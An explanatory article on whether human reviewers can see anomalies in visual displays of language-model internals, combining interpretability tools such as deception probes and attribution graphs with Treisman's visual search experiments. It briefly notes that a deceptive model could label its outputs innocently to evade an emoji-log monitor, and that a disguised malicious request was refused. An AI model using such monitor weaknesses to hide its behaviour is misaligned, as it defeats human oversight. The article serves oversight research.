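# Can human reviewers spot anomalies in displays of AI model internals at a glance?

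## What reviewers see when they inspect a model's internals

Interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes between input and output. A large language model computes millions of these numbers for a short passage of text, far too many to read, so researchers turn them into pictures such as grids of coloured cells, tinted text, scatter plots, and diagrams of nodes and arrows. Most people who look at these pictures want to learn how a model works, but some have the narrower job of deciding whether anything inside it has gone wrong.

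*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) displays text from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model made by Meta, with each word shaded according to a deception score. Red marks the deceptive end of the scale and blue the honest end. The same passage is shown from two runs, which differed only in whether an instruction before the conversation told the model to be a deceptive assistant or an honest one. Because the words are identical in both, a reviewer deciding whether the model is behaving properly would have to rely on the colours and the scores they represent.

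### Units, model features and circuits

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing elements called units or neurons. Each unit outputs one number for a given input, called its activation. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a new list of activations for each token. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model in which the list for one token at one layer has 3,584 entries.

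Most units in a model don't stand for just one thing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, and any one unit takes part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition. Because of it, a bright cell in a picture of raw activations rarely has a meaning that a person could state.

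Researchers instead look for model features. A model feature is a pattern of activation, usually spread over many units, that corresponds to some property of the input or the computation, such as the presence of the word "digital" or the topic of basketball. Vision scientists also use the word "feature", but for simple visual properties such as redness or slant. A model feature has no visual features of this kind until someone draws it.

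A probe looks for one model feature that its builder already has in mind. It is a small classifier that takes in a model's activations and returns a single score. Bajwa and Poesio started from 306 true statements, cut the last five words off each, and paired every fragment with both the honest and the deceptive instruction. The simplest of their probes takes the average activations μ⁺ over the deceptive cases and μ⁻ over the honest ones, and uses the difference as a direction:

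θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new token with activations x gets the score θᵀx, which grows as x moves along that direction. A high score therefore means that the activations resemble those of the deceptive training examples. This resemblance may not indicate deception, because the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in the training data. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on data of a different kind from the training set.

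A sparse autoencoder needs no concept to start from. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to recover x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder is trained to recover the original numbers accurately while keeping few entries of f active. Each entry is a candidate model feature, and typically fewer than 1 percent of entries are active on any one input. The autoencoder that Kim and colleagues studied turns Gemma's 3,584 numbers into 16,384, and dictionaries of 262,144 entries are also common. Nobody looks at every entry, and researchers who check by hand usually check about a hundred.

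In a joint overview by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath treat probes and sparse autoencoders as complementary, with probes used to test a hypothesis and autoencoders to help generate one. A deception probe may react to deception but miss every other fault, while an autoencoder gives a reviewer tens of thousands of features to inspect and no indication of where to begin.

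Both tools show what a model represents, but not how the model uses that information. To learn that, researchers look for a circuit. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as the part of the network that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. An attribution graph is a circuit-like picture for a single prompt. It shows the model features active on that prompt, with arrows for their estimated influence on one another and on the output.

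### What each visual channel carries

Any display consists of marks, such as cells, words, dots or nodes. Each mark has visual channels that can represent data, such as position, hue, size, opacity and shape. Designers choose which channel represents which quantity, and their choices vary between tools.

The activation heat map is the most direct display. Each cell's position identifies a unit, layer or token, and its colour shows the activation. A similar-looking grid can instead use colour to show categories. For example, Seth and colleagues lay out the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in a 12-by-12 grid. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one token to another.) A dark square marks a head that a search algorithm ranked among its top fifteen components, and a coloured square marks a head to which earlier researchers had assigned a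 role.

Coloured text also comes in two versions. In a probe display such as Bajwa and Poesio's, the hue behind a word shows the probe's score. On a page that describes one model feature, the opacity of the tint shows how strongly the feature is active at that word, a convention that Kim and colleagues take from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such pages. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the page also shows passages in which the feature is active and the tokens that it makes most and least likely to come next. The reader infers a meaning for the feature from what the passages share. In one of the paper's examples, the tint falls on the ends of plural noun subjects.

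Opacity can show the size of an activation, but it has no natural way to show whether the activation is negative. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a model of Python code whose negative activations have meanings of their own, so the model's pages show the most positive and most negative examples side by side. For example, one unit responds positively to the keyword "for" and negatively to the function "sorted". Kim and colleagues point out that a page about a single model feature can also hide a flaw. An autoencoder sometimes splits one concept, such as mathematical vocabulary, between two model features with no sensible boundary. Each feature looks sound on its own page, so the flaw appears only when somebody compares the two.

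Scatter maps are meant to show everything at once. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), researchers ran one million photographs through an image classifier and kept one list of activations from each. They placed similar lists near each other on a flat map, drew a grid over it, and averaged the lists in each cell. An icon in the cell depicts the kind of image that would produce the average, and the cell's size shows how many activations it contains. When a viewer picks a class such as "fireboat", each icon's opacity shows how much it contributes to that class. Averaging makes the map readable but makes anomalies harder to find, because one strange case among hundreds of ordinary ones barely shifts the average and has no mark of its own.

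Diagrams of circuits use more channels at once than any of these. CircuitKIT, the software library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, draws components of the network as nodes and the paths between them as lines. The colour of a node shows its type, for instance whether it is an attention head or an MLP sublayer (the part of a layer that processes each token on its own). The size of the node shows its attribution score, an estimate of how much the component matters to the behaviour under study. The opacity of a line shows the score of that connection. To get the scores, CircuitKIT's basic method runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version that should change the answer. If x_u and x′_u are the outputs of component u in the two runs, and L is a measure of success on the task, the connection from u to v scores

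s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v

or, in words, how much the output of u changed, multiplied by how sensitive success is to what v receives.

On such a diagram, an unusually important component is a big node, and an unusually important connection is a dark line. Other anomalies are harder to see. Suppose that on some task the big nodes are normally attention heads and the MLP nodes are small. A big MLP node would then be strange, but many other nodes are big and many others have the MLP colour, so a reviewer would have to look for the combination of size and colour. Psychologists call this a conjunction search.

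The reviewer also needs to know which algorithm produced the picture. Seth and colleagues ran six of them on GPT-2 Small, using a well-studied task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The three algorithms that use gradients, as the formula above does, found 60 to 67 percent of the attention heads that earlier work had identified. Another algorithm, CD-T, found none of those heads, and twelve of its fifteen top-ranked components were MLP sublayers. Yet its circuit still reproduced the behaviour when the researchers switched off the rest of the network. Large MLP nodes would therefore be normal in a CD-T diagram but surprising in one from the other algorithms, even though the model is the same.

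### How an attribution graph comes about

CircuitKIT's nodes are whole components, each of which may have several functions. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built graphs from model features instead, so that each node would have a meaning. They start with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLP sublayers instead of reconstructing its own input. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million model features.

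The transcoder then replaces the MLP sublayers, but it reproduces their output imperfectly. In a small research model, the version with the transcoder predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, and they freeze the attention patterns (how much weight the model gives each earlier token) at their original values for that prompt. The two versions' final outputs then match exactly, although they may still compute them in different ways.

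The second reason for freezing is that one model feature's influence on another can then be calculated by multiplication. The arrow from source s to target t has the weight a_s · w, where a_s is the activation of the source and w is a fixed connection strength. The weights of all the arrows into a model feature add up to exactly the input that determines whether it becomes active. The finished graph has four kinds of node: active model features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms, and the candidate next tokens.

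Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so pruning follows. The researchers take the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, and scale the arrows into every node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of weights, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence along paths of every length, where I is the identity matrix. They rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, keep the top of the list until it accounts for about 80 percent of that influence, and then thin out the remaining arrows with a looser cut at about 98 percent. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in five hundred, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20 percent. For one prompt, in which the model had to complete the acronym of an invented security group, Ameisen and colleagues report how the graph shrinks as the threshold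 drops. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts of the graph that are still present and are not error terms.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in a graph of 27 nodes, but it leaves out much of what happened in the model. Many prompts give graphs with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, even after pruning. Part of this size comes from repetition. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that similar model features often emerge in several layers, so one concept can occupy several nodes. Users therefore merge related nodes by hand into groups called supernodes. Even so, the method has spread since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available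 to anyone through a viewer on Neuronpedia, where users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the overview by Lindsey and colleagues.

Pruning can hide faults from reviewers because it ranks nodes by their influence on one output, so even a very odd model feature disappears if it has little bearing on that output. Error terms can also hide the cause of a behavior. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly every node above the scrambled words was an error term, with no meaning and no arrows leading into it, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Reviewers might particularly want to examine unusual prompts like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text does worst on them.

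### Three kinds of anomaly

An anomaly is a departure from how a model's internals normally behave in comparable circumstances. Identifying one requires a baseline, which might come from other prompts, an earlier version of the model, or knowledge of how the task ought to work. An anomaly does not necessarily mean that something is wrong, because a harmless but unusual question will produce unusual activations.

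The simplest anomaly is an extreme value, a single activation or score far outside its usual range. It is easy to show with a single visual channel, such as colour, if the scale extends far enough. If a colour scale stops at the ordinary maximum, a value ten times too large appears in the same red as one that is merely high.

In a joint anomaly, each value is ordinary on its own but the combination is rare. Suppose that two model features are each active on one prompt in ten. If they were independent, both would be active on about one prompt in a hundred. If both are in fact active on only one in 100,000, a prompt that activates both is very unusual. A reviewer would miss this on separate pages for the two features, or on a heat map with a cell for each, because each activation would look normal.

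The remaining kind of anomaly concerns connections. The graph may show an arrow that shouldn't be there, such as one from a customer's name to a loan decision. Or an expected connection may be missing, which leaves nothing for the reviewer to see. Ameisen and colleagues met a version of this problem in Haiku, which has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about someone well known. To understand why the model sometimes invents an answer, a researcher has to ask why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but by default the graph shows only active features. The team found the inactive ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. They knew what to compare because they already had a suspicion. Lindsey and colleagues still list identifying important suppressive connections as an open problem.

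The kind of anomaly inside the model does not determine how it looks on screen. A badly chosen colour scale can hide an extreme value, and a program that computes how rare a combination is could colour a joint anomaly bright red. It is still unclear whether an anomaly in a real display would pop out, meaning that a person finds it in about the same time however many other marks surround it, or whether the reviewer would have to search for it. One possibility is that reviewers can see anomalies at a glance, because a well-designed display makes the odd mark look unlike its neighbours. Another is that real anomalies require slow search, because they lie in combinations and connections that no single colour or size reveals. Software could also first reduce the anomaly to one visible signal. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares an indicator of deception to the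 "check engine" light in a car. Or software could do the searching and leave people to judge what it finds. In a trial reported in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a program annotated 1,000 graphs and a language model picked out those worth human review.

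## Treisman and Gelade's experiments on feature and conjunction search

The best-known experiments on pop-out appear in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980). People looked for one odd letter on a white card, a much simpler display than a circuit diagram. Each letter had a colour and a shape, much as a node in a circuit diagram has a colour and a size. Treisman and Gelade wanted to know what happens when neither property alone identifies the target. A reviewer faces the same problem when looking for one big MLP node among big attention heads and small MLP nodes.

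### Feature integration theory

In the theory, a dimension is a range of variation, such as colour, orientation, brightness or direction of movement, that one part of the visual system analyses independently of the others. A visual feature is a single value on a dimension, such as red on the dimension of colour. Psychologists have to find out by experiment which dimensions the visual system uses, because they can't work this out from physics alone.

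On this account, people see an object in two stages. In the first, the visual system registers the visual features in all parts of the scene at once, before the viewer attends to anything. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, describe the result as a stack of separate maps, one each for red, blue, vertical and so on. Without attention, a viewer can tell from a map whether its visual feature is present and roughly how much of it there is, but not where it is or which other visual features share its location.

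In the second stage, attention selects one location and binds the features that the maps record there into an object, such as a red vertical line. Treisman and Gelade compare attention to glue because it joins features in this way. Attention then moves to another location.

Two predictions about search follow. Someone looking for the only red mark in a display needs to know only whether the red map is active, so the number of other marks shouldn't matter. If the target is a red vertical line among red horizontal lines and green vertical lines, the red map and the vertical map are both active whether or not the target is there. The viewer then has to attend to the lines one after another, so the search should take longer with every line added. The search slope is the extra time per item. Treisman and Souther use the term "pop-out" for slopes below about 5 or 6 milliseconds per item.

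### Looking for a green T

In Experiment I, six people aged 24 to 29 looked at cards showing 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. Apart from the target, every letter was a brown T or a green X. In the conjunction search, the target was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts. In the feature search, people looked for either a blue letter or an S, so they still had to keep both colour and shape in mind. Half the cards contained no target. People pressed one key if they saw a target and another if they didn't.

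When the target was present, each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the conjunction search and 3.1 milliseconds to the feature search. On the best-fitting lines, finding the green T among 30 letters took about 1.26 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds for the blue letter or the S. When the green T was the only letter on the card, people responded to it at least as fast as to the other targets, so it wasn't hard to recognise in itself.

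On cards without a target, the slopes were 67.1 milliseconds per letter for the conjunction search and 25.1 for the feature search. The relation between the present and absent slopes matters because it gives a clue to how people searched. Suppose that someone checks letters one at a time, spends t milliseconds on each, and stops on finding the target. On a card with n letters and no target, they have to check all n. If there is a target, it is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so on average they check (n + 1)/2 letters. With a for the time that everything else takes, the expected response times are

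target absent: a + t·n

target present: a + t·(n + 1)/2

The slope with a target present should therefore be half the slope without one. In the conjunction search, the ratio was 0.43, and search times rose in an almost perfectly straight line. Treisman and Gelade concluded that people scanned the letters at about 60 milliseconds each and stopped when they found the target.

In the feature search the ratio was only 0.12. Treisman and Gelade proposed that people noticed a target automatically, but when nothing popped out they tended to look over the card before answering no. A reviewer viewing a display of a model's internals might likewise spend time confirming that nothing is wrong, even where a fault would have been obvious.

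Search times that rise in a straight line with the number of items don't prove that viewers scan the items one at a time. Treisman and Souther acknowledge that, on some models, a viewer who examined all the items at once could produce the same pattern, and later theorists have disputed whether searches divide into two kinds. Whatever causes the slopes, a designer can still use them to tell how much search time each extra mark adds.

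Conjunction search was less accurate as well as slower on cards with more letters. People missed 8.2 percent of the targets on cards with 30 letters, compared with 3.8 percent on the smaller cards. They knew exactly what to look for, and half the cards contained a target.

A professional reviewer would get practice from looking at many displays. Two of the six people continued the conjunction search for 13 blocks, or 1,664 trials. They got faster over about the first seven blocks and then levelled off, but their times still rose in a straight line with the number of letters. This is a very small sample, and Shiffrin and Schneider had reported a different result in 1977. In their experiments, people learned to find certain letters without scanning, as long as a letter that was once a target never served as background. Treisman and Gelade suggest that these people may have discovered a single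 visual feature that distinguished each target, such as the tail of a G. Either way, the targets stayed the same throughout, whereas a reviewer looking for unfamiliar faults has no fixed target to practise on.

### Why some searches are slower than others

Treisman and Gelade designed Experiment II to test whether people scanned for the green T because they had to combine visual features or simply because it was a hard target. It used only conjunction targets, in square grids of up to 36 letters. In the easy version, people looked for a red O among green Os and red Ns. In the hard version, they looked for a green T among green Xs and blue Ts, with green and blue inks chosen to be very similar.

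| Search | Slope with target present (ms per item) | Slope with target absent (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S (Experiment I) | 3.1 | 25.1 |
| Green T (Experiment I) | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| Red O, distinct colours and shapes (Experiment II) | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| Green T, similar colours and shapes (Experiment II) | 55.1 | 92.4 |

The similar inks and shapes made the search nearly three times slower, but in both versions search time rose in a straight line with the number of letters, and the ratio of target-present to target-absent slopes was not far from one half. So a designer who picks distinct colours and shapes can make a conjunction search much quicker, but on this evidence can't turn it into pop-out. The slopes understate the difficulty of the hard version, because people also missed 20.7 percent of the targets on cards with 36 letters. That figure excludes two people whom Treisman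 and Gelade dropped because they couldn't keep their misses on the large cards below 30 percent.

Experiment III showed that a search can be slow even when the target isn't defined by a conjunction of features. People looked for a black ellipse of medium size among smaller and larger ones. Size alone defined the target, yet the search was on average considerably slower than the search for the green T, and some responses took as long as three seconds. Each additional ellipse increased the search time by less than the one before. Treisman and Gelade think people had to move their eyes around the card to judge such small differences in size, but took in several ellipses together at each stop.

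The ellipses matter for displays of model internals because they show that an anomaly in a single visual channel does not always pop out. For example, a unit that normally has either a very low or a very high activation might have a middling one on one prompt. On a heat map, its cell would have a middling shade among light and dark cells. Although the anomaly is a single value in a single channel, the reviewer would face a search much like the one for the medium ellipse.

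The parts of a shape can also form conjunctions. In Experiment IV, people took 27.2 milliseconds per item to find an R among Ps and Qs, but only 9.7 to find it among Ps and Bs, although an R looks more like a B than like a Q. Treisman and Gelade suggest that this is because a P and the tail of a Q together make an R, so the maps contain all the parts of an R even when there isn't one on the card. Designers who distinguish nodes by small icons made from a shared set of lines could run into this problem.

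### Groups and regions

A reviewer may be looking for an odd patch rather than a single odd mark. Treisman and Gelade tested this with cards on which an unmarked boundary divided a grid of 25 letters into two areas. People sorted a pack of 24 cards by whether the boundary was horizontal or vertical. Those who held the pack face up took about 16 seconds when the areas differed only in colour or only in shape, hardly longer than when the boundary was a drawn line. They took 24.4 seconds when one area held red Os and blue Vs and the other held blue Os and red Vs. Most people stopped trying to see the boundary and worked out its position by locating all the letters of one kind. By the same reasoning, if a display shows two values in separate visual channels, such as colour and shape, an anomaly in how the values combine could fill a whole region and still not stand out.

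Grouping similar items can make a conjunction search easier, though. If all the red Os are on the left of a card and all the blue Xs are on the right, a viewer can find a blue O by looking for blue on the left and then for an O on the right. Treisman (1982), in *Perceptual Grouping and Attention in Visual Search for Features and for Objects*, tested such displays and found that people seemed to scan group by group instead of item by item. Putting all the MLP nodes of a circuit diagram in one column would help a reviewer in the same way, because an unusually big node would differ from its neighbours only in size.

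A larger display can also hide something that would stand out in a smaller one. Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* describes a red circle that is easy to see among green ones but becomes much harder to find when there are other red items in the display, even some distance away. Heat maps of a whole model can have the same problem. An activation that is very unusual for its own layer may be normal three layers up, and on a shared colour scale its cell will be the same red as many others.

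### Illusory conjunctions

If attention binds visual features together, people who can't attend to each item should sometimes combine them wrongly. In experiments Treisman and Schmidt published in 1982, people saw two digits and several coloured letters for about a fifth of a second. They had to report the digits first, then any letters and their colours. On about a third of trials, they combined the colour of one letter with the shape of another, such as reporting a green T when the only T was red. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction. According to Treisman, such reports were nearly as common as correct ones.

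Treisman and Gelade found that people can know what is in a display without knowing where it is. They briefly showed people two rows of six letters and asked them to name the target and mark its place. When the target had a unique visual feature, such as the colour orange, people who put it in completely the wrong place still named it correctly 68 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When only a conjunction of features set the target apart, people who made the same error did no better than guessing.

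The theory's explanation of illusory conjunctions has only partly held up. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, attribute many of them to crowding, in which items placed too close together interfere with each other. Crowding is strongest away from where the viewer is looking and can't explain errors between items that are far apart, so they studied those errors separately. People reported two digits and then a coloured letter, while a second coloured letter served as a distraction. If visual features were mixed up only within the attended area, errors should have occurred only when both letters lay between the digits. But the position of the distracting letter hardly mattered. Errors were most common when the target lay just to the inner side of a digit, as though attention to the digit had cast a shadow over it. Henderson and McClelland conclude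 that people can correctly perceive a few objects at once, provided that the objects aren't too close together and they aren't attending to something else.

This makes the limits on a glance seem less severe than they did in 1980, but it helps little with a dense circuit diagram. Dozens of nodes and labels are often packed closely enough to cause crowding, and a reviewer who is reading one label may well see one node's colour as belonging to another.

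### When two channels act as one

Some pairs of dimensions can be bound without attention. Psychologists call two dimensions separable if people can easily attend to one and ignore the other, and integral if they can't. *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli* (Edmunds, Milton and Wills, 2025) gives size and brightness as an example of separable dimensions, and the saturation and brightness of a colour as an example of integral ones. *REFRESH*, a paper on models of similarity, points out that the distinction applies to pairs. Hue, for example, is separable from size but integral with saturation. Many pairs fall in between.

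The visual system seems to start with separate values even for an integral pair, and to combine them very quickly. Edmunds and colleagues tested this by showing people three reddish squares and asking which was the odd one out. With two seconds to look, people nearly always judged by overall similarity. With a tenth of a second, they relied on saturation alone or brightness alone in 12 to 14 percent of blocks of trials, compared with 1 to 2 percent when they had two seconds.

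Treisman and Gelade expected a pair of integral dimensions to behave as a single visual feature, so that an unusual combination could pop out. Their experiments used colour and shape, which are separable, so this was only a prediction for integral pairs. CircuitKIT shows a node's type by its hue and its attribution score by its size. These channels are also separable, so a reader can attend to either but has to search for an odd combination. If that prediction is right, a rare combination might be visible at once in a diagram that showed two quantities as the saturation and brightness of one patch, because each combination would have its own shade. However, the reader would struggle to read off either quantity. According to *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, integral dimensions interfere with each other when people have to ignore one of them, but help when the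 two vary together. They are therefore better suited to showing the same score in both dimensions than to showing two separate scores.

### Finding what isn't there

In the experiments described so far, the target had a feature or combination of features that the other items lacked. Treisman and Souther tested what happens when the target lacks a feature that the other items have. Eight students looked at cards with 1, 6 or 12 circles. In one search, the target was a circle with a short vertical line through its base, and all the others were plain. In the other, the target was the plain circle, and all the others had the line.

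Both searches used the same two shapes, a plain circle and a circle with a line, but swapped which one was the target. The circle with the line popped out, with search time rising by 4.0 milliseconds per item when it was present and 2.9 when it was absent. For the plain circle, search time rose by 19.7 milliseconds per item when it was present and 38.9 when it was absent, a ratio of about one to two that suggests people scanned the items one by one. They missed the plain circle 13.9 percent of the time on cards with 12 circles, while every other error rate was below 4 percent.

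Psychologists call this a search asymmetry, and the feature maps offer an explanation. When only one circle has a line, the line produces activity in a map that would otherwise be inactive, and the viewer can detect that activity without knowing where it came from. When eleven of twelve circles have a line, the map is active whether or not one circle lacks a line, so the viewer has to check each circle to find the one without it.

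Treisman and Souther add a rough calculation for targets that merely have less of a visual feature than the other items. Suppose an item with a lot of the feature produces 5 units of activity in the map and an item with little of it produces 1. Twelve weak items give a total of 12, and replacing one with a strong item raises this to 16, an increase of a third. Twelve strong items give 60, and replacing one with a weak item lowers this to 56, a drop of 7 percent. The smaller the relative change, the smaller the groups in which the viewer has to check the items. If line opacity works this way, an unusually strong connection among faint ones will be easier to find than an unusually weak connection among dark ones.

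Suppose every node in one part of a circuit diagram should have a line to the output, and one doesn't. Like the students who looked for the plain circle, the reviewer will probably have to check the nodes one by one. The reviewer's task is in some ways harder, because the students knew what was missing and all the other circles had it. The nodes of a real circuit differ in their connections, so the reviewer has to know which connections to expect. In a pruned attribution graph, a line may also be absent because it fell below the threshold.

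Two further results suggest a way round the problem. When Treisman and Souther asked people to find an item that was not green among green items, search time barely rose with the number of items, by 3 milliseconds per item or less. People could look for another colour, red or black, instead of a lack of green. In another of their experiments, a circle with a gap popped out among closed circles, whatever the size of the gap, probably because the loose ends of a line are a visual feature. Finding a closed circle among circles with small gaps took 33.6 milliseconds per item.

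A missing connection is therefore easier to see if the display gives it its own mark. The software could draw every expected connection, in green if the model has it and in red if it doesn't, so the reviewer would look for a red line among green ones. It could also draw a broken outline around any node that lacks an expected connection and closed outlines around the other nodes. The reverse arrangement would make the search slow again. Both methods require someone to list the expected connections first.

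## The case that reviewers can see anomalies at a glance

Treisman's results suggest that an anomaly will pop out if the display gives it a visual feature that no other mark has. A proposal on an AI safety forum would build on this effect to put the human visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, "in the loop" of AI oversight.

The proposal separates slow oversight, which takes days or weeks, from fast oversight, which takes seconds or minutes. In slow oversight, people collect logs, run experiments on a model's internals and decide whether to change its training. In fast oversight, someone watches a model at work and decides on the spot whether to block an output or shut the model down. According to the proposal, people read too slowly for this, but vision takes in more information, processes the whole scene in parallel and is better at picking up anomalies.

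The simplest suggested display is an emoji log, in which the model labels its own outputs with, for example, a magnifying glass for searching or a warning sign for uncertainty. Another colours each word by a probe's score, and could show two probes at once through hue and saturation. Activations could also be turned into a continuous video or into pictures, showing a dog when they represent a dog. For hundreds of AI agents working on one project, a single video could combine all their activations, or a swarm of coloured particles could show each agent's state.

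A red particle in a blue swarm should pop out. An out-of-place picture of a dog may not, because the viewer has to recognise the dog and know that it doesn't belong. The emoji log is hardly a display of internals, because the model chooses the labels, and a deceptive model could choose innocent ones.

According to the proposal itself, people may not be needed for this. Weak AI systems that people already trust can probably do whatever a person can do in minutes, and if so they can take over fast oversight too. People would still have a role where the weak systems aren't robust enough, and in high-stakes decisions rare enough to justify the cost of human labour. But if such decisions are rare, a reviewer can often take longer than a glance, unless the danger is also urgent. The proposal includes no trials of its displays, so the evidence for it has to come from other fields.

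### Visual features that people detect in one look

Designers of charts and maps have used research like Treisman's for decades. *Attention and Visual Memory in Visualization and Computer Graphics*, by Healey and Enns, lists 16 visual features that psychologists have found to be preattentive: orientation, length, closure, size, curvature, density, number, hue, luminance, intersections, terminators (the loose ends of lines), 3D depth, flicker, direction of motion, velocity of motion and lighting direction.

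The usual test for seeing something at a glance is whether people can do a task on a large display in less than 200 to 250 milliseconds. The eyes need at least 200 milliseconds to start moving, so anyone who succeeds within that time has done it in a single look. Healey explains in *Perception in Visualization* that experimenters put the items in random places so that nobody can direct attention to the right spot in advance.

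To run the test, experimenters either leave the display up until the viewer answers and measure the time, as Treisman and Gelade did with their cards, or remove it after a fixed exposure and count the errors. Either way, they vary the set size and check whether performance stays nearly constant. The fixed-exposure version is closer to fast oversight, where the picture may have changed before the reviewer can look again.

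Healey and Enns keep the word "preattentive" because it suggests speed and ease, although they accept that attention affects even this early stage of vision. They report that people can use preattentive features to find one odd item, see a boundary between two groups, follow moving items and estimate how many items of a kind there are. A supervisor of a particle swarm might therefore notice, without looking at any single agent, that about a third of them had turned red.

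This research gives the view its widest support, because a designer can assign any number computed from a model to any of these visual features. If one number captures an anomaly, some display can make it pop out. The designer still has to choose the mapping well, because small differences in hue slow people down and search asymmetries apply here too. For example, a sloped line stands out among vertical lines, but a vertical line does not stand out among sloped ones.

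Large displays add another difficulty, because people see detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Krekhov and Krüger write in *Deadeye* that some visual features become less reliable away from the centre of vision, while motion and flicker still work well there. Motion or flicker would therefore suit an alarm on a wall of screens. Krekhov and Krüger also point out that a visual channel reserved for making items pop out can't carry data. Their solution is to show the important item to only one eye, which makes it pop out without changing its colour, shape or position. That would be useful in a circuit diagram that already uses hue, size and opacity, but someone must first decide which item is important.

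### Massive activations

Some anomalies that researchers have found inside neural networks consist of a single extreme value. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) report striking examples in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and plotted the activations at a middle layer in three dimensions, with tokens on one horizontal axis, positions in each token's list of activations on the other, and magnitude as height. Out of about 40,000 activations, at most four rose far above the rest. They found the same pattern in other models.

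| Model | Largest magnitude | Tenth largest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 45.7 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 43.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 182.8 | 0.3 |

A peak 10,000 times the height of its surroundings is easy to see in a plot, but these activations may not have been discovered that way. Sun and colleagues write only that they found them while examining the models' activations, which could mean looking at plots or sorting numbers. They soon define a massive activation numerically, as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. By 2025, researchers were routinely using such rules. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) uses a threshold of 1,000 to identify massive activations in a model that combines sound with video of the speaker.

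A reviewer will see the massive activations in a heat map at once but may see nothing else. If a heat map of LLaMA2-7B uses a linear colour scale that goes up to 2,622, the tenth-largest activation is less than 2 percent of the way up the scale and looks much like the median.

Massive activations are also a normal part of how these models work. In LLaMA2-7B they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two positions in the list, and their values hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values didn't change accuracy, so the model uses them as constants. A reviewer new to the plot would raise an alarm on every prompt, and an experienced one would learn to ignore its most conspicuous feature.

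Researchers needed more than the plot to find out where the peaks come from. A different team with a first author of the same surname, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through the layers. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 64 blocks of computation, the fourth block adds the extreme values and the 62nd adds values of the opposite sign that cancel them. For each affected position, the fourth block computes approximately

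output ≈ λ(sᵀh)²

where h is the block's input for a token, s is a fixed direction and λ is an exceptionally large number. Most tokens have little in common with s, so their outputs stay small. A token that lines up with s gets an enormous output, and because the affected positions share nearly the same s, they all spike together.

Other work adds detail without settling the matter. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single number in the input to the layer that produces them, and finds that an assumption behind an earlier explanation approximately holds in only one of six models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) tracks them during training instead of through the layers.

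### Attention sinks

Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of a model's attention despite carrying little meaning. Attention is often shown as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. A sink appears as a bright column.

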